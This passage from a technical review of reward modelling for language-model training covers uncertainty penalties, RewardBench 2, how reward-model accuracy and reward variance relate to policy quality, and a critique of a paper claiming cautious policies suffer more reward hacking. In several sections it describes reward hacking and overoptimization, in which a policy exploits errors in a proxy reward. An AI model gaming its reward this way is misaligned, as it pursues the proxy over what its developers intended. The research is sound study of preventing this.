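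The researchers measure calibration separately. They compare predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true, and do the same for the upper and lower bounds that the intervals imply. When tuning each method, they discard settings with large calibration errors before applying the ranking score. The bounds count as wrong only if the true frequency falls outside them, so very wide intervals pass this check easily. The ranking score makes up for that, since a model with very wide intervals is rarely confident.

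The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the 20 small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting checkpoint mattered more than the method. Methods that freeze the network did much better when they started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model than from a general Qwen3 language model. Adapters and dropout did better than those methods when starting from the general model, since they can adjust the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

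The ranking score favours this conclusion because it depends heavily on accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of pairs and reports no uncertainty, every judgement counts as confident and its score is 900/920 − 100/280 = 0.62, well above the 0.42 of the less accurate model with informative intervals. So the finding is partly that a better reward model makes fewer mistakes. This is still useful advice for a developer, since a better starting checkpoint needs no extra compute to run. The study didn't train any policies, so it can't show which estimate best prevents overoptimization.

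### Penalise, filter or label

Once a developer has an estimate of uncertainty, the most common use is a penalty. Zhai and colleagues train the policy on

reward − β × (uncertainty − average uncertainty so far),

where the average keeps the typical penalty near zero. They argue that the KL penalty alone leaves a gap. If a bad response has become half as likely as it was under the starting model, the logarithm of the ratio is −0.69, so the KL term gives that response a small bonus when the policy happens to sample it. An uncertainty penalty can still lower its reward. On Reddit summaries and helpfulness prompts, they found that the penalty was central to reducing overoptimization.

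Filtering removes uncertain responses from training. In the example of the brief tip, dropping the padded answer lowers the group's mean from 9 to 5.3. The concise answer, at 8, then gets a positive advantage, which it did not get with reweighting. But the policy learns nothing from the responses the filter removes, including good ones of an unfamiliar kind.

Active learning uses the same estimates to find the pairs that most need a label. In the Bayesian example, the diagonal entries of S were 101 for length and 1 for citations. Labeling one more pair that differs only in length lowers the uncertainty about length from 0.0995 to 0.0990, while labeling one that differs only in citations lowers the uncertainty about citations from 1 to 0.71. Simplifying S so that each new pair adds its own term makes it quick to update after every label.

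Some methods instead choose pairs with nearly equal scores. This is simpler, but scores may be close either because the model has learned too little to tell the answers apart, in which case a label helps, or because the answers are equally good, in which case more labels only confirm the tie. Active learning also depends on a reliable estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. The curation behind Skywork-Reward-V2 avoided this dependence by using human-checked labels to find the model's mistakes.

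### Does caution backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more conservative policy can suffer more reward hacking in later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems against the mean score of three small reward models. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. If this result held up, it would undercut the usual advice to start from a cautious policy. It would be weaker evidence about uncertainty penalties, since the experiment varied only β.

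The design can't support the claim, because the paper reports only one result for each of the three β values, with no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers fall in rising order one time in six by chance, so a rank test on three results can't reach the 0.05 significance level that the paper reports. The later training stage also used a KL penalty proportional to β, so the runs differed in both stages, and either difference could have caused the result.

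The measure of damage is an even bigger problem. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their own starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up the difference wherever it is positive. For the lowest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because this policy got no problems right at the first check, so the formula divided its later accuracy by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. If that constant was the usual one for 32-bit numbers, about 0.00000012, an accuracy of 36% would produce −3 million. Any correct answer would then make the difference hugely negative, and the run would accumulate little "damage" however much it exploited the reward models. The difference was mostly negative overall, which means that accuracy had grown proportionally more than the proxy reward, the reverse of reward hacking.

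The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-β policy's answers were slightly closer to the training data. The paper's proposition is that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in the appendix shows it rising. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but this could be chance because the runs weren't repeated. A fair test would hold the later KL penalty fixed, repeat each run several times and report plain accuracy alongside the proxy reward.

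## Which properties of a reward model predict a better policy

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes too much compute, so developers usually choose one by its score on a benchmark, which measures how well it ranks answers of known quality. This makes sense only if the reward models that rank answers most accurately also produce the best policies.

### How RewardBench 2 works

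The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Its prompts come from existing tests of language models. If a developer later runs those tests on the policy, its results may agree with the reward model's RewardBench results partly because both use the same prompts.

The Allen Institute for AI and its partners wanted mostly new prompts for the successor, *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones:

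| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer good |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Its result is correct, by majority vote and a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as the rules for that kind of request require |
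| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked and not a slightly different one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers, all of which should beat every wrong one |

In the first five domains, a reward model gets a point only if it scores the good answer highest of the four. The Ties score gives 60% weight to ranking every right answer above every wrong one, and 40% to whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

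Leading models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model that beats any one bad answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

### Best-of-n and PPO give different answers

The team had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests of subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open fine-tuned model. A reward model's benchmark score predicted its average test result well, with a correlation of 0.87. The reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation more likely. The team also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

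The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. The team trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged the policies' scores over nine tests. The untrained policy scored 54.1. These are some of the results:

| Reward model's starting model and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
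| Tulu, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu data | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but it could not rank the decent ones by the quality of the policies they produced. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. They scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but their policies all ended between 59.5 and 60.7.

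The three reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later fine-tuning was enough to reduce the gain. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Training the reward model only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also reduced the gain, though by less.

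The cause is unclear. The Llama-based reward models gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling, so they could rank Tulu's ordinary answers. Best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats, whereas PPO can move it much further, to answers that these reward models may score badly. The team also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own starting model, which might push a Tulu policy towards writing like Llama. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three mismatched models. Still, the team sensibly advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished model.

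### Data, starting model, size and algorithm

The *RewardBench 2* team trained 120 reward models in all, varying one ingredient at a time. The best benchmark score for each combination was:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

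Combining the datasets raised scores by 1.5 to 8.8 points over the better single dataset. Replacing Tulu with Llama Instruct added 4.6 points, and moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 3.3. The starting model mattered most in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9%. A second pass over the data sometimes helped, although the usual practice is to stop after one.

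These gains did not carry over to PPO. Starting the reward model from Llama Instruct raised its benchmark score but lowered the policy's score. Among otherwise matched reward models, adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data made no clear difference to the resulting policies. *RewardBench 2* cites an earlier comparison by Ivison and colleagues that also found similar PPO results from reward models of differing accuracy.

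Better data made a large difference to the policy in the Skywork-Reward-V2 tests, as did the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. But in the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the best PPO policy beat a DPO policy trained on the Tulu preference data by only 0.4 points. No ranking of data, algorithm and reward-model size by importance holds across these studies, probably because their policies and tests differ so much.

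### Which accuracy to measure

If accuracy predicts PPO results poorly, the way researchers measure it may be the reason. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained with a different share of its labels reversed. They used each model as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's.

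Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the link weak. A correlation of 0.75 seems stronger than that, but the test was easy because the reward models differed only in the number of random errors in their labels. Even so, reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.

The team then changed the test set in several ways:

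- **Answers from the policy's own starting model** gave no consistent improvement. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO.
- **The quality of the answers** mattered more. Pairs of a middling and a poor answer predicted best-of-n better, and pairs of an excellent and a middling answer predicted PPO better. PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to judge more excellent answers.
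- **Five answers per prompt instead of two** raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget of comparisons, the extra answers helped for best-of-n but brought no significant advantage for PPO.
- **Different prompts** from those used to evaluate the policy weakened the correlation for PPO, and it fell further as the team rewrote more of them.

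Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was nearly useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise. As Gao and colleagues showed, each extra point of proxy reward would then bring a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward. Wen and colleagues relate accuracy to this fraction with an integral that they solve numerically, but it has a simple exact form:

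fraction = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)).

To see why, take two answers and divide the gold difference and the noise difference between them by their respective standard deviations. The results are the coordinates of a random point in the plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The proxy ranks the pair wrongly when the noise difference, before scaling, has the opposite sign to the gold difference and is larger in magnitude. Those directions cover an angle of 2·arctan(noise deviation / gold deviation) out of 2π, so the error rate is arctan(noise deviation / gold deviation)/π. Rearranging gives the formula.

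Each point of proxy reward brings 0.21 points of gold reward at 65% accuracy, 0.5 at 75%, and 0.90 at 90%. Some of the measured best-of-n results departed clearly from this curve. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell as *n* grew, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict such falls, because they come from errors on unusual answers.

### The accuracy paradox

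Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue that too much reward model accuracy can hurt the policy. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training to get a range of accuracies, such as 49% to 69% for relevance. On all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

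The evidence is weak because other reward models judged the policies, and these were barely more accurate than the best ones under test. The relevance judge was 69.6% accurate, compared with 69% for the most accurate relevance model. The figures for factuality were 77.8% and 77%, and for completeness 70.9% and 70%. There were also many moderately accurate checkpoints but only one most accurate checkpoint, so a moderate one would often produce the best result by luck. Chen and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting, but they never trained a policy on a nearly perfect reward model.

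For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate reward model, but for factuality its scores were less varied.

### Reward variance and training time

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why variety in a reward model's scores can matter. Reward variance is the variance of these scores over answers sampled from a given policy, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are.

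Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how long policy-gradient training takes to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The limit applies to both gold and proxy reward. It holds because the policy gradient depends on how far each answer's score is from the average, so when likely answers have nearly equal scores, the gradient almost vanishes. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts, because the higher derivatives are tiny too.

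Suppose a prompt has three likely answers, and y₁ is truly better than y₂, which is better than y₃. The policy writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A fourth answer is almost impossible, and two reward models both score it −1:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Model A ranks every answer correctly and Model B swaps y₂ and y₃, but the theorem's limit on training time is about 14 times as long for Model A. Multiplying all of Model A's scores by 50 wouldn't be a valid fix, because the fourth answer's score would then fall outside the theory's range of −1 to 1.

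The difference at the first step is even larger than we would expect from the limit. If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For y₁, the best answer, this is 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.008) = 0.0024 with Model A and 0.2 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.152 with Model B. The gradient is therefore about 63 times as large with Model B, and that model's mistake about the other two answers does little harm.

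Best-of-n would choose correctly with Model A because it uses only the ranking of the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

Low variance on a prompt is a much smaller obstacle for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In a large group without the fourth answer, y₁ would get an advantage of 1.6 with Model A and 2.0 with Model B. The policy would then learn at about the same speed from either model, but only Model A would rank the answers correctly.

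Two further theorems have consequences for benchmarks. The first is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, and some almost wholly inaccurate one makes it fast. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it gives one good answer a very high score. The second is that there are pairs of reward models in which each is better for a different group of policies, because the same scores can be spread out over one policy's likely answers and nearly equal over another's. The theorems prove that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

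### Testing variance on language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for six passes over its prompts. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers already in the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth was the gold model with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order. After they had put all the rewards on a common scale, the models compared as follows:

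| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Only UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model even raised gold reward faster than training on the gold model. But with longer training on a learned model, gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

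After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But these figures come from six reward models, one of which is the artificial, squeezed model. Among the other five, variance always rises with accuracy on the policy's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two led to better policies. Only the squeezed model separates them, and it shows that very low variance can limit the policy's gain even when the reward model ranks answers perfectly.

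A second experiment used four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model to train with differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gains in gold reward. High variance makes a policy quickly learn what the reward model rewards, even where the reward model is wrong.

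### Variance between unequal answers

Viswanathan and colleagues replied in 2026 that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Variance between answers of different quality helps, and variance between equally good answers does harm. If answers fall into tiers of equal quality, the total splits exactly into two parts:

reward variance = variance between the tiers' average scores + average variance within tiers.

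Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers, two right and two wrong. One reward model gives both right answers 1 and both wrong answers 0. Another gives 1 to one right answer and one wrong answer, and 0 to the other two. Both have a reward variance of 0.25, but the first model's variance comes entirely from the difference between right and wrong answers. The second's comes entirely from differences within each group, so its rewards carry no information about correctness. Reward variance, the measure Razin and colleagues use, can't distinguish the two models by itself, but it can when combined with accuracy.

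Their clustering method gives equal rewards to answers with similar scores, which removes some of the variance within tiers. Clustering lowered the official Ties score of all four reward models they tested, from 67.7 to 45.1 for GRM and from 80.2 to 69.8 for Skywork V1, yet the clustered rewards often trained better policies. Part of the drop occurs because clustering gives some right and wrong answers the same reward. The official score counts such a tie as a serious failure, but in training it only provides no signal.

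### Errors that help and errors that trap the policy

Errors also differ in how much they affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Razin's paper by several of the same researchers, classifies errors by their effect on a policy trained with policy gradient.

An error in the reward model's score does little harm if the answer still scores below the average for the policy's answers, because training moves the policy away from that answer anyway. The exception is an excellent answer scored this low. Giving a bad answer a very high score can lead to reward hacking. Scoring an answer of middling quality too low can even speed up learning.

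Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining 69% is spread over many bad answers with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. With a separate weight for each answer, the gradient is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains so much faster that the best answer's probability falls. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, its rewards barely vary, and it can take a very long time to shift to the best answer.

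If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average becomes −0.98. The best answer is now the only one above average, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough. The proof assumes that raising one answer's probability does not directly raise the probability of similar answers. In a real network, a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may be a useful step towards it.

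The same reasoning applies to partial credit. The team used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to follow two formatting rules at once. When the policy already followed one rule far more often than the other, giving half a point for each rule could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving a point only for following both could lead it to learn both. When the policy followed the two rules about equally often at the start, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the policy learned both rules with partial credit and neither with the strict reward. The strict reward also requires some fully correct answers at the start, and in the heart-disease experiment almost no answers earned the pass-or-fail reward.

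### Rare answers and long training

Whether errors on rare answers matter depends on how far training goes. Shang and colleagues prove that these errors have almost no effect if the answers are improbable enough at the start of training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective, and that policy can make a rare answer common.

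Suppose all answers are equally good, and a reward model is exact except that it overrates 1% of them by 2 points. With a KL weight of 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of the overrated answers by e⁴, or about 55, so they make up 36% of its output. If the reward model instead underrated the same 1% by 2 points, those answers would almost disappear from the output. The average squared error on the starting policy's answers is 0.04 in both cases, so the two reward models would score the same on an ordinary test.

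The two theories are compatible because Shang and colleagues' result covers a limited training time. Under their theorem, the longer training lasts, the smaller the initial probability of the misjudged answers must be. In a simple case, each extra unit of time shrinks the allowed probability by a factor of at least e¹⁰, about 22,000. Early in training, a developer can largely ignore errors on answers that the policy almost never writes. Over a long run, or with a weak KL penalty, the ones that the reward model overrates can come to dominate the policy's output.

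Higuchi and colleagues analyse reward models trained with each example weighted in proportion to e^(score/β), so that high-scoring examples count more. This improves the fit on the outputs that the optimised policy is likely to produce. With a very small β, however, a few misleading high scores dominate training. The researchers recommend a larger β while the network is still learning which features matter, and a smaller one later. Their proofs cover a simplified setting in which the reward depends on a single hidden direction in normally distributed data, so the advice is still a hypothesis for language models.

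### An accuracy score that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues turned their categories into a new benchmark score, harm-aware accuracy, which compares each rejected answer's reward with both the preferred answer's reward and the policy's average reward. If the policy's average is 2.0, and a reward model gives the preferred answer 1.0 and a rejected one 1.5, this is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would move the policy away from both answers. To compute the average, a developer has to sample answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

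The team trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 public reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

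ArmoRM is a questionable stand-in for human judgement, since it did poorly in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments. But Shang and colleagues did not rely on it alone, and found similar trends with another gold model and with a GPT model as the judge. A reward model's accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the outcome much better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2.
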